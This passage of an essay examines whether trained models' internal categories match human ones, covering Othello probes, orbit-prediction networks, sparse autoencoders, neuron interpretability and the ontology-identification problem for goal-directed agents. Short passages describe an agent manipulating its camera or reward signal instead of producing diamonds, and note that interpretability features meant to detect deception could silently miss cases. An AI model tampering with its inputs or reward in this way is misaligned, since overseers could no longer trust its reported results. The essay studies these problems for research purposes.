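Theirs, Black's turn (white):   −a + b + c < 0
```

Adding the first two gives c > 0, and adding the last two gives c < 0, so no such weights exist. The colour depends on the product of m and t, which a weighted sum cannot compute but a small neural network can. The score of about 75 percent fits this explanation. Around 53 percent of squares are empty, so a probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of the others at random would be right about 76 percent of the time.

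This is a small, solved case of ontology mismatch. The researchers' first categories did not correspond simply to the network's, and the nonlinear probe succeeded because it could convert between them. With the right terms, the conversion fits in one sentence: "mine" means black on Black's turn and white on White's. Cantwell Smith's account implied that short translations of a learned model's categories would lose accuracy, but this one loses almost none. However, Othello is about the easiest possible case. Its world is already divided into 64 squares with three possible contents, so nobody had to work out what counts as an object. The rules of the game also suggested the right terms, and researchers could check them against the true board.

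Nanda and colleagues warn of "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model, since a probe can test only the categories that somebody thought of. One alternative is to let the probe form its own categories. In *Asking without Telling*, Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020) trained probes only to tell names from other noun phrases, but gave each probe 32 unlabelled groups to sort the names into. People's names formed a clear category in probes of ELMo, an early language model, but probes of BERT, another early model, grouped them with places and nationalities. An ordinary probe trained to pick out people might have succeeded on both models and missed the difference.

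### Changing one square

To test whether the Othello network uses its internal board, Li and colleagues altered that board in the middle of a computation. They adjusted the network's internal numbers until the probe's reading changed, for example from a white disc on E6 to a black one. Then they let the network finish and compared its top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 positions, the predictions had an average of 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed. Without the alteration, the average would have been 2.68. The method also worked on boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce, for which the network cannot have copied its answers from any game. The average there was 0.06 errors, against 2.59 without the alteration.

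With the categories "mine" and "theirs", the alteration requires only addition. Nanda and colleagues turned one of the opponent's discs into the player's own by adding the probe's direction for "mine" to the network's internal numbers, which left only 0.10 errors per position. Adding the direction for "empty" to erase a disc left 0.02. These experiments are much stronger evidence than the probes' accuracy, because they show that the network's moves depend on the states the probes found.

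The network also appears to use shortcuts to predict legal moves without working out the whole board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the thirtieth move, the correct set of moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in a game, most of the remaining empty squares may be legal moves, so a rough rule about what surrounds an empty square might be enough. Altering the network's internal board still changed its predictions at that stage, which suggests that it uses the board as well.

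### Good orbits, wrong forces

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus, which is enough to predict where they will be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force that depends on the two masses and the distance between them, F = Gm₁m₂/r². Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's force law in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025).

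The researchers simulated 10 million sequences of planets moving around a star, with up to ten planets in each. They divided each axis of space into 7,000 bins, so that every position became a pair of symbols. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with 109 million weights to predict the next symbols. In new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions (an R² above 0.9999). Its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating the planet's last position.

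Accurate predictions are not enough to identify the description a network uses, so Vafa and colleagues tested its inductive bias, meaning which patterns it favours when several fit a small amount of data, as a learner must favour green over grue. They created 100 small tasks, each with 100 examples, in which the answer was a simple function of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They then fine-tuned a copy of the network on each task, continuing its training on the new examples. If the network described solar systems in Newton's terms, systems with similar masses, positions and velocities should have received similar answers across the tasks. Instead, the copies often gave similar answers for very different systems and different answers for nearly identical ones.

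Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the network to output the gravitational force. On our own solar system, with 1 percent of the true forces as training data, its predictions were poor. They then used 9,000 simulated systems, plus two points from each of the 1,000 systems on which they would test it. To find out which law the predictions followed, they used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran it on five samples:

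```
Newton's law:  m₁m₂ / r²

Sample 1:      (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂)
Sample 2:      cos(cos(2.19 m₁))
Sample 3:      cos(sin(0.48 / m₁))
Sample 4:      sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)
Sample 5:      cos(cos(exp(m₂)))
```

Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance, r. For comparison, Vafa and colleagues gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, and had it predict each force from the two most similar examples. The search then found Newton's law in all five samples, so the data were enough for a learner with the right categories.

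Vafa and colleagues write that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. This is slightly overstated, because all five samples came from the same fine-tuned network and the search returns a formula even if no short one fits. The network's predictions more likely followed no short law at all, which is still a failure.

An earlier study, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024), found a similar gap in models trained on New York taxi routes. Two routes that end at the same intersection allow the same onward journeys, and the study tested whether the models treated them that way. A model trained on random routes scored 100 percent when the test covered only the next turn, but 50 percent when it covered longer continuations.

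### Was it the training or the test?

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the orbit network's failure partly to the 7,000 bins. The network starts with a random list of numbers for each bin, so it has to learn from the data which bins are neighbours. The best linear estimate of a planet's coordinate from Vafa and colleagues' network had an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a blurred cloud. That matters because Newton's law needs accurate distances. In a simpler, one-dimensional experiment, Liu and colleagues found that doubling the number of bins required about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map.

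Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by giving a network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. At first, small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away, but adding noise to the training data fixed this. The network then predicted better than the ones that used bins, but it still did not produce Newton's description. When it had 100 past positions available, linear probes could read the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). When they limited the network to the last two positions, the R² for the force rose to 0.999 and the R² for the ellipse fell to about 0.9.

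A standard approximation shows why two positions favour force. If r(t) is the planet's position at time t, Δt a short interval and a(t) the acceleration, then:

```
r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²
```

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line. The last term corrects for gravity using the planet's acceleration, which is force divided by mass. A network with only two positions can compute little else. With 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse and continue the curve. This gave more accurate predictions over long periods because a fit to many points is less sensitive to noise. Anyone selecting for accuracy alone would have picked the network with Kepler's description. Liu and colleagues chose a window of two because they knew Newton's equation needs no more, so people still supplied part of the answer.

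Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that fine-tuning all of a network's weights can destroy the knowledge the test is supposed to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained network unchanged and read the force from it with a linear probe. On 50 test sets outside the training range, the probe's readings correlated at 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.45 for the same kind of probe applied to the raw positions and 0.05 for the fully fine-tuned network. Fine-tuning also made speed and distance, but not mass, harder to read from the neurons it changed most.

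Fine-tuning can also hide a model's failure to learn. Internò and colleagues tested networks that had failed to learn how a simulated supernova develops. A linear probe for the gas's internal energy had an average error of 140 percent, which correctly exposed the failure. Full fine-tuning reduced the error to 18 percent, because the network learned the answer during the test.

Internò and colleagues attribute the damage in the orbit network to narrow data, since every star in their fine-tuning set had the same mass. That is a fair criticism of the test on our solar system, which has only one sun. It explains the five strange formulas less easily, because Vafa and colleagues say they drew the systems behind those formulas from a range in which the heaviest stars have ten times the mass of the lightest. The probe's readings also had an average error of about 25 percent, and the formula fitted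 to them contained 1/r² plus some leftover terms. This is consistent with Liu and colleagues' diagnosis, since an imprecise map of positions would lead to errors in the force.

Both replies also rely on probes. Nobody changed the network's internal representation of the force to see whether the predicted orbit changed, which is the kind of intervention that made the Othello evidence convincing. In Liu and colleagues' data, the star's pull depends only on the planet's position, which the network receives as input, so information about the force is always present and the probe measures only how directly the network represents it. The replies show that the original test underestimated what such networks contain, but they don't show that the networks use force to predict orbits.

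### When prediction settles the categories

Vafa and colleagues write that the promise of large trained models rests on a presumption that learning to predict sequences can uncover deeper truths. Applied to categories, the argument is that accurate prediction requires tracking the world's structure, so a sufficiently accurate model will end up with the categories people use.

But prediction requires only the distinctions that affect the predictions. Two different Othello boards can allow exactly the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks to output the board, many of the boards contained mistakes but still had the correct set of legal moves. In another test, they gave boards random labels and checked whether a network assigned the same label to different sequences of moves that led to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer trained on Othello scored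 0.70 and an untrained one scored 0.71. On the less arbitrary task of judging which colour had more discs, however, training raised the transformer's accuracy from 75 to 96 percent, which would be surprising if the network contained nothing like a board.

Two boards that allow the same moves now may allow different ones later, so predicting a whole game does require the distinction at some point. A transformer can put this off, because it has the full list of moves available at every step and can work out what it needs afresh. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, call an internal state a belief state if it predicts the future as well as the whole history does:

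```
P(future | internal state) = P(future | whole history)
```

Training a transformer to predict the next symbol does not guarantee that its internal state contains everything needed to predict the rest of the sequence. Teoh and colleagues proved that the state does contain this if the network also learns to predict its next state from the current state and the next symbol, and both kinds of prediction are perfect. The current state then gives the next symbol, the two together give the next state, and so on to the end of the sequence.

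Even with this guarantee, the description can take more than one form. If we know the star's mass, we can calculate a planet's position and velocity from its elliptical orbit and its place on that orbit, or do the reverse. Both descriptions are complete, just as labelling the pieces in the board game "mine" and "theirs" gives the same information as "black" and "white" to anyone who knows whose turn it is.

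Accurate prediction therefore pushes a model towards a particular human category only if no other description would predict as well across the training data. Random Othello games nearly meet this condition, because whether a move is legal depends on what is on particular squares and the games cover a huge variety of boards. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and found that they had learned very similar features of the board. Championship games give weaker results. Even the best nonlinear probe of Li and colleagues' network trained on them got 9.4 percent of squares wrong, and Vafa, Chen and colleagues found that a model trained on championship games had not recovered the true rules. It is unclear whether the experts' narrower choice of moves caused this, because there were also far fewer games.

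Orbits do not meet the condition, because an ellipse predicts them at least as well as a force does. The ellipse is also a human category, and Kepler used it to describe orbits without Newton's law. A network that only continues undisturbed orbits gains nothing from learning about force, which becomes useful when the same law must also cover tides, falling objects and spacecraft that fire their engines.

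## Attempts to list the concepts inside a language model

The Othello researchers could list in advance what their network might represent, but nobody can do that for a language model. Some researchers have therefore tried to split a trained model's internal states into basic units and then work out what each unit represents. A complete set of these units, with labels, would be an ontology drawn from the model instead of written by hand.

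### More concepts than neurons

Neurons, the simple units that make up a layer, are hard to use as a list of concepts because one neuron can respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. A well-known example in an image-recognition network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues describe one proposed cause, superposition, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. In superposition, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction, meaning a pattern across many neurons, instead of its own neuron.

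A state of only two numbers can hold three concepts this way if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

```
Cat:   ( 1.00,  0.00)
Car:   (−0.50,  0.87)
Cup:   (−0.50, −0.87)
```

We read a concept by multiplying the state by that concept's direction, number by number, and adding the results. If only a cat is present, the readings are 1 for cat and −0.5 for each of the others, and discarding negative readings leaves just the cat. If a cat and a car are both present, their directions add up to (0.50, 0.87), and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, which are weaker but still correct. If all three concepts are present, their directions cancel out and every reading is zero. Superposition therefore works only when few concepts are present at once, which is plausible for language because most sentences involve only a few concepts. A state with hundreds of numbers instead of two has room for a great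 many directions that barely interfere with one another.

Someone who looked only at the first number would see it respond to all three concepts. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding and looked for the directions instead.

### A dictionary for internal states

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that people train to find such directions. It converts an internal state x into a longer list f, in which most numbers are zero, and then tries to rebuild x from that list. In a common version:

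```
f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)
x̂ = W₂f + b₂
Loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|
```

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training adjusts the weights W₁, b₁, W₂ and b₂. Each position in f is a feature with its own direction, and the full set of features is the dictionary. The first part of the loss measures how far the rebuilt state x̂ is from the original. The second part adds up the active features, so it favors short lists of them. The builder sets λ to decide how much accuracy to give up for a shorter list.

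In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues trained eight sparse autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model whose state at that layer consists of 768 numbers. The autoencoders ranged in size from 768 to 98,304 features, but on average only 35 to 44 were active at a time. To label a feature, a person or another language model reads passages where it is active and looks for what they have in common.

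Rewarding short lists has a side effect, which Leask and colleagues illustrate with coloured shapes. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A six-feature dictionary can have one feature for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square needs two active features. A nine-feature dictionary can have one for every combination, so a blue square needs only one. Both rebuild every picture perfectly, but the second part of the loss is 2λ for the six-feature dictionary and λ for the nine-feature one (or 1.41λ in the many designs that fix the length of every direction at 1). Training will therefore favour the nine combinations if the dictionary has room for them, even though the network itself used six concepts.

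### Splits and gaps

Features also tend to split as the dictionary grows. A single mathematics feature in a small dictionary may become separate algebra and geometry features in a larger one. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one feature for words starting with a small "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". These splits do little harm because a person can recognize the pieces and recombine them.

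Chanin and colleagues also found a worse problem, which they named absorption. They tested whether features track a word's first letter, because the right answer is always known. One feature of the language model Gemma 2 2B seemed to mean "starts with S" and was active on most such words, but not on "short". A feature for the word "short" was active instead, and its direction included a "starts with S" component. This component was about a fifth as large as in the main feature, but the "short" feature was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. Switching off the "short" feature made the model much worse at naming the word's first letter. When the researchers removed the "starts with S" component beforehand, switching the feature off no longer had a significant effect.

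The loss function explains the gap. In one of their artificial examples, a general concept is present 25 percent of the time, and a specific concept is present 5 percent of the time, always together with the general one. Let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. The average of Σ|fᵢ| for the two features is then:

```
0.05 × (2 − δ) + 0.20
```

This is 0.30 without absorption and 0.25 with complete absorption. The rebuilt state is perfect in both cases, so training favours the dictionary with the gap. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every sparse autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer features active at once.

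A person who reads twenty passages in which the feature is active will label it "starts with S" and see no sign of the exception. The label is then wrong and nothing warns the person, much as MYCIN gave no warning when it was wrong about cholera. The error matters little for spelling, but Chanin and colleagues point out that people might rely on a feature to detect bias or deception. An ordinary probe identified first letters better than the features of any dictionary they tested on Gemma, although someone had to think of looking for first letters before training the probe.

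### Dictionaries of different sizes

Leask and colleagues asked whether a large enough dictionary would settle on one correct list. They compared the directions in their dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 features. In the larger dictionary, 657 features (43 percent) had no close match in the smaller one, including a feature for the phrase "make sure". Adding the unmatched features to the smaller dictionary reduced its error by almost 10 percent, so they carried information it had missed. Between two dictionaries of the same size, 94 percent of features had close matches. The method is therefore fairly repeatable at a given size, but the results don't indicate which size to choose. The error kept falling up to the largest dictionary, from 2.72 to 1.14.

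Larger dictionaries contain both new concepts and compounds of old ones, so their features are not more basic than those of smaller dictionaries. Leask and colleagues trained another sparse autoencoder to rebuild the directions of a 49,152-feature dictionary from a smaller set of 2,304. It used an average of about four of these per feature. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. These parts are easy to understand, but across the whole dictionary such breakdowns accounted for only 55 percent of the variation in the directions.

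Leask and colleagues call the choice of dictionary size subjective and advise researchers to pick whichever size suits the task. Engineers treat hand-written ontologies the same way, and for many purposes this works well enough. It works less well for showing that a model has no concept of deceiving its user, because a concept missing from the dictionary may still be in the model.

### The return to neurons

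In the autumn of 2026, several researchers argued that giving up on neurons had been a mistake. Cammarata, who had helped discover the example that introduced superposition, rejects the usual account of it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. The essay reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that count each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Of these, roughly 90 percent had one main job, about 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent were not yet understood. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

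Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models, and argues that many apparent mixtures make sense once you know how they developed. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata acknowledges that the 90 percent figure is rough, because it depends on how weak an activation must be to be ignored and on what counts as one thing.

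The technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), measured how many activations matter. In a related Qwen model, setting the weakest 92.2 percent of activations to zero increased the prediction error by only 2.9 percent. This makes the task easier, since researchers can concentrate on the strong activations, which they can also describe most precisely.

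*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic, examines what a neuron contributes as well as what activates it. An active neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. One neuron in a Llama model was active for two seemingly unrelated inputs, a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John, and in both cases it made the word "John" more likely. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. That figure is a share of cases, whereas Cammarata's 90 percent is a share of neurons (with each sign counted separately), so the two results support the same general conclusion, but neither confirms the other's figure.

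Even if every neuron had a clear meaning, the list of neurons a model uses to handle one word would be too long for anyone to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous reply, repeated the test of weak activations on 23 models, allowing the same 2.9 percent increase in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each word or word fragment fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The same problem may affect other units, such as the features of sparse autoencoders, since *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are an equally sparse set of features.

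The two camps may also be partly describing different parts of the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream, where compression is more necessary, but not in the neurons. The GPT-2 dictionaries came from the residual stream, so finding neurons without superposition would not refute what Leask and colleagues found there. But some of the disagreement is real, since Turner, Wu and Batson, in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (August 2026), still started from the position that neurons are polysemantic.

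Researchers using sparse autoencoders, like those behind the new work on neurons, tend to assume that a direction stands for the same thing at any strength. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that pushed a model towards four different tasks, depending on how much of it Hewitt added to the model's internal state. This proves that a direction can have several meanings. It doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such directions, because Hewitt trained this one for the purpose.

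### Who supplies the label

Cyc's ontologists chose each category and its name together, but a trained model forms its categories first and people name them afterwards. A neuron's label is therefore a testable hypothesis. Tigges and colleagues gave a language model a neuron's description and asked it to predict whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95 percent of the time when the comparison passages were random text. This is good evidence that the descriptions have content. But the test is fairly easy, because random passages are unlikely to resemble the ones that activate the neuron, so it might miss a gap like the one at "short".

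In a harder, practical test, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons by their descriptions and effects and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on human-labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received further training.

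People also still decide how finely to divide the world. Whether the neuron for "John" has one meaning depends on whether one is counting words or people. The builder of a sparse autoencoder chooses the size of its dictionary, and a model's designers choose its number of neurons. Cammarata trained image networks across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that a small network might have a single neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for specific cars. The designers chose only the number of neurons, and training determined where the divisions fell, whereas Cyc's builders had to decide both.

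### Robins and penguins

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer et al., 2025) compared models' categories with human ones. It used three psychological studies from the 1970s, which together sort 1,049 items, such as "robin" and "chair", into 34 categories. The studies also recorded people's ratings of how typical each item is of its category. For example, a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin.

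The researchers took the vectors for these items from more than 40 models and grouped them with k-means, which puts each vector in the group whose average is closest. They scored how well the groups matched the human categories on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models' input vectors scored about 0.45 on average, and the vectors from each model's best layer about 0.55. BERT-large, an early model with 340 million weights, scored 0.60, which matched or beat models a hundred times its size. Models therefore form broadly human categories without anyone entering them by hand, and larger models do not necessarily match the human categories more closely.

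Agreement within categories was much weaker. Shani and colleagues measured how similar the vector for each item, such as "robin", was to its category's vector, such as "bird", and compared this with human ratings of typicality. For most models the correlation was below 0.2, and BERT reached only 0.38. They conclude that models miss much of the internal structure of human categories. The models may instead represent typicality in a form that this measure does not detect, just as the first linear probes on the Othello network failed to detect the discs' colours.

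They also argue that models compress information more aggressively than people do. Their score is the number of bits needed to identify an item's group plus the spread of the vectors within each group, and lower is better. The models' groups always scored lower than the human categories. This is weak evidence for their claim. The score measures spread in the model's own vectors, and k-means chooses groups that keep that spread small, so the human categories had little chance of scoring lower.

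The agreement of 0.55 also depends partly on the researchers' decision to set k-means to produce as many groups as there were human categories. The result shows that a model's vectors fall into roughly human groups when researchers specify the number of groups, but it doesn't show how many the model itself distinguishes.

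## When a goal is stated in categories the agent abandons

A slightly wrong label on a neuron does little harm if people use it only to study the model. The error matters more if they use the same category to tell a system what to do, because the system may later replace the description of the world that the category belongs to. Researchers first examined this problem with imaginary agents, programs that choose actions to reach a goal. The goal is usually a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every possible state of the world, and the agent picks the actions with the highest expected number.

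### A machine for making diamonds

*Diamond maximizer* (Yudkowsky, 2015) asks how to specify an agent that would make as much diamond as physically possible, given vast computing power. Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, chose diamond because it is far easier to define than happiness. The agent's utility rises with the number of carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, and with how long they stay bonded. A carbon atom is defined as any nucleus with six protons. If nobody can specify even this goal, the complexity of human values is not the only obstacle to giving machines the goals we want.

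*Ontology identification problem*, an article on Arbital, a website Yudkowsky started, divides the difficulty in two. The builders may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of, and even if they do, they may not know how the agent's model of the world represents diamonds. Ontology identification is the task of finding what in a model's internal description corresponds to a given human concept.

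The article illustrates the second difficulty with AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI considers every program that could be producing its sensory inputs and favours simple ones that have predicted well. One of these programs may contain a detailed model of the surroundings, but there is no general rule for finding the diamonds in that model. People know the meaning of only the program's outputs, which must match what the agent's camera records. If they told the agent to obtain pictures of diamonds, it could arrange for its camera to receive such pictures.

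Suppose the builders instead allow only hypotheses in a format they understand. They know the physics of about 1900, so every hypothesis is a universe of indivisible atoms. Each atom has a number for its element, 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms bonded to it. The goal is then easy to write:

```
Utility = number of type-6 atoms whose list
          contains exactly four type-6 atoms
```

Then the agent's experiments reveal nuclei and quantum effects. It cannot adopt nuclear physics, because no hypothesis in its format describes a universe without indivisible atoms. Its simplest remaining explanation is that a gigantic computer, itself made of indivisible atoms, is simulating quantum physics and sending the results to the agent's camera. The agent would therefore try to create more diamond in the universe outside the simulation and would place no value on the diamonds we know. Arbital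 points out that an agent that assigns zero probability to universes made of quarks behaves exactly like one that does not care what happens in them.

A sensible agent would conclude that carbon atoms had always been nuclei with six protons, and go on making diamonds. Arbital calls this step "utility rebinding" and states that nobody had even a candidate formula for it. That claim is slightly unfair to a 2011 attempt, though it covers only very simple models.

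### Carrying the utilities across

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagined an agent that replaces its model of the world. The agent's utility function refers to states of the old model, so it may not be well defined in the new one, and the agent cannot plan until it has translated its goal. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis. Defining the goal in terms of the agent's inputs, such as a reward signal, would avoid the crisis because the inputs stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejected this because the signal only stands in for the changes people want in the world, and the agent may try to manipulate it.

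In de Blanc's method, both models are finite-state machines. At each step the agent acts, the world enters one of a fixed number of hidden states, and the agent's sensor gives a reading that depends on that state. For each action, a table T lists the probability of moving from any state to any other. A table A lists the probability of each sensor reading in each state.

The method looks for two probabilistic maps, φ from new states to old ones and φ⁻¹ from old states to new ones. (Despite the notation, φ⁻¹ need not exactly reverse φ.) With 0 for the old model and 1 for the new, the maps should make these statements as nearly true as possible:

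```
φ⁻¹ T₀ φ ≈ T₁     and     φ T₁ φ⁻¹ ≈ T₀     (for every action)
A₀ φ ≈ A₁         and     A₁ φ⁻¹ ≈ A₀
```

Each product is applied from right to left. The first translates a new state into old terms, uses the old model to predict the effect of an action, and translates the prediction back. The result should match the new model's direct prediction. The second does the same in the other direction, and the last two compare the sensor readings the models predict, which should also match. De Blanc measured each mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. If an outcome is certain and the approximation gives it probability q, the divergence is −ln q, which is zero when q is 1.

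A case smaller than de Blanc's own shows the arithmetic. A detector points at one spot and reports "carbon" or "nothing". The old model has two states, Carbon with a utility of 1 and Empty with a utility of 0. The agent then learns that carbon can be carbon-12 or the heavier carbon-14, so its new model has three states. The detector responds to both forms. The only action is to wait, which changes nothing if we ignore carbon-14's slow decay. The best maps are:

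```
φ             Carbon-12   Carbon-14   Empty
Carbon            1           1         0
Empty             0           0         1

φ⁻¹           Carbon      Empty
Carbon-12       0.5         0
Carbon-14       0.5         0
Empty            0          1
```

With these maps, all but the first of the four statements are exactly true. If the spot holds carbon-12, the new model predicts that it still will after the wait, but a prediction made through the old model gives this a probability of only 0.5. The divergence is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. Carbon-14 adds the same amount, for a total of 1.39, and no other pair of maps gives a lower total.

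Each new state then gets the average utility of the old states it maps to. Carbon-12 gets 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1, carbon-14 also gets 1, and the empty spot gets 0. This matches Yudkowsky's definition, which allows any number of neutrons.

In De Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and it can tell whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. A program started with random maps between the old squares and the new ones and repeatedly made small improvements. The best of ten runs matched each end with the same end of the old corridor, the second and fourth squares with the old second and third, and the middle square with each of those two about half the time. The right end therefore kept its utility of 1 and every other square got 0, as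 most people would expect.

### Where the method is arbitrary

Suppose the agent had wanted to stand on the second square of the old corridor. The same maps would give the new second square a utility of 1 and the middle square a utility of 0.503. The second figure reflects only how similarly the squares behave, since nothing in the old goal implies that the middle square is half as good. Even that similarity is rough. An agent that steps right from the middle square is certain to reach the fourth, but predicting the step through the old model gives a probability of about 0.36.

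The carbon example has a worse problem. The labels could be changed so that the detector reports "sparkle" or "nothing", the old states are Diamond and Empty, and the new ones are Diamond, Glass and Empty. All the numbers would stay the same, so glass would get a utility of 1. De Blanc deliberately required the maps to depend on the structure of the models and not on the state labels, so the method has to treat glass as it treats carbon-14, although most people who asked for diamonds would accept carbon-14 but not glass.

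Other choices also affect the answer. The search found several different solutions that no small change could improve. The score weights all mismatches equally, so a state the agent will never visit counts as much as one it visits daily. A reader in the online discussion *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc* asked why the method uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which changes if the two distributions are swapped. De Blanc called the method ad hoc and too slow for large models, and offered it as a starting point.

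Colthurst (2013) also objected to the final step. Suppose a robot on a line with positions 0 to 9 values each position at its own number, and then discovers that there are really 100 positions, ten new ones for each old one. Carrying the utilities across gives positions 30 to 39 a utility of 3 and position 40 a utility of 4, so the robot has no reason to move from 30 to 39 but a good reason to move from 39 to 40. Colthurst thought the robot would want a smooth function such as x/10. A commenter replied that de Blanc's maps are probabilistic and can therefore change smoothly, but nothing in the method makes them do so. Colthurst's solution was to give the robot "meta-preferences", for example for smooth, symmetrical or simple utility functions. The builder would have to supply these too, before knowing what the robot will discover.

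### One problem or several?

So far the examples have involved a finer description of the same things. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, a thesis at the University of Tartu, calls this a change of granularity and argues that ontology identification is an umbrella term for several problems of unequal difficulty. Even changes of granularity differ greatly:

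| Relation between old and new categories | Example | What the agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| A law links each old category to a new one | Heat and the motion of molecules | The linking law |
| Many different new states can realize one old category | Pain, which different patterns of brain activity can produce | A way to recognize what the states have in common |
| The new theory replaces the old concepts | Mass in Newton's physics and in Einstein's | An understanding of both theories |

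Pärnpuu separates these from changes of context, in which the level of detail stays the same. An agent that drives people to work to help the economy may learn astronomy and find that one trip is worth practically nothing on the scale of the universe. It should ignore that larger context. But a language program that has dealt only with letters should take punctuation into account once it discovers it. Social categories change for another reason. What counts as a person has depended on law and custom, so an agent has to study how people speak and behave, which wouldn't help it learn about undiscovered physics.

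The division is useful because it shows that success with heat is little evidence of success with pain or personhood. However, even the easiest class is harder than Pärnpuu suggests. "A carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons" is a good linking law, but somebody must still decide whether the number of neutrons matters. Arbital compares carbon-14 to chimpanzees. Once we describe people in terms of brain areas and abilities, chimpanzees turn out to have some of them and lack others, and no fact about brains settles how much we should care about chimpanzees. Translating a goal can therefore require a new value judgement.

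### People manage without a formula

Wei Dai's essay *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012) describes a robot that collects spare change until a prankster replaces its everyday model of the world with particle physics. Its utility function takes a list of household objects as input, so it crashes when the new model provides none. People seem to survive such changes easily. One commenter replied that learning that apples are made of atoms had not made them difficult to eat.

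Dai's explanation was that people never do the translation. Their values stay attached to a model of the world that contains themselves, other people and ordinary objects, and they consult physics only where it helps. They can want to relieve pain without deciding which movements of particles count as pain. Dai doubted that this would still work in a future with many copies of one mind, or with minds that merge.

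The diamond agent with indivisible atoms also kept its old ontology, with absurd results. The difference seems to be that the agent required its atoms to be the bottom level of reality, whereas people accept that an apple is both an apple and a collection of atoms. Arbital calls a description with several such levels a multi-level map. It says that any realistic agent will probably need one, but that nobody had worked out how to reason with it, even given unlimited computing power.

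Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes that if something we value turns out to consist of something else, we should by default value that instead, which is close to what people do. Someone who values warmth should go on valuing it after learning that heat is the disordered motion of particles. But if that person had also counted the "heat" of chili peppers as warmth, the rule would not settle whether they should still value both. The blog post *Ontological Crises* (2018) notes that the right answer seems fairly obvious in the usual examples. Human experience is good evidence that an agent can handle such cases without a formula, but weak evidence about cases where the answer is less obvious.

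### Goals that nobody wrote down

Another objection is that no one would build the diamond agent. A comment beneath Arbital's article on ontology identification argues that the problem arises only from the example, which leads people to write out a model of the world and point to the diamonds in it. An agent that learned what a diamond is from its observations could repeat that learning process after its model of physics changed. Pärnpuu likewise expected that neural networks might solve the problem implicitly, without a separate internal part for each category.

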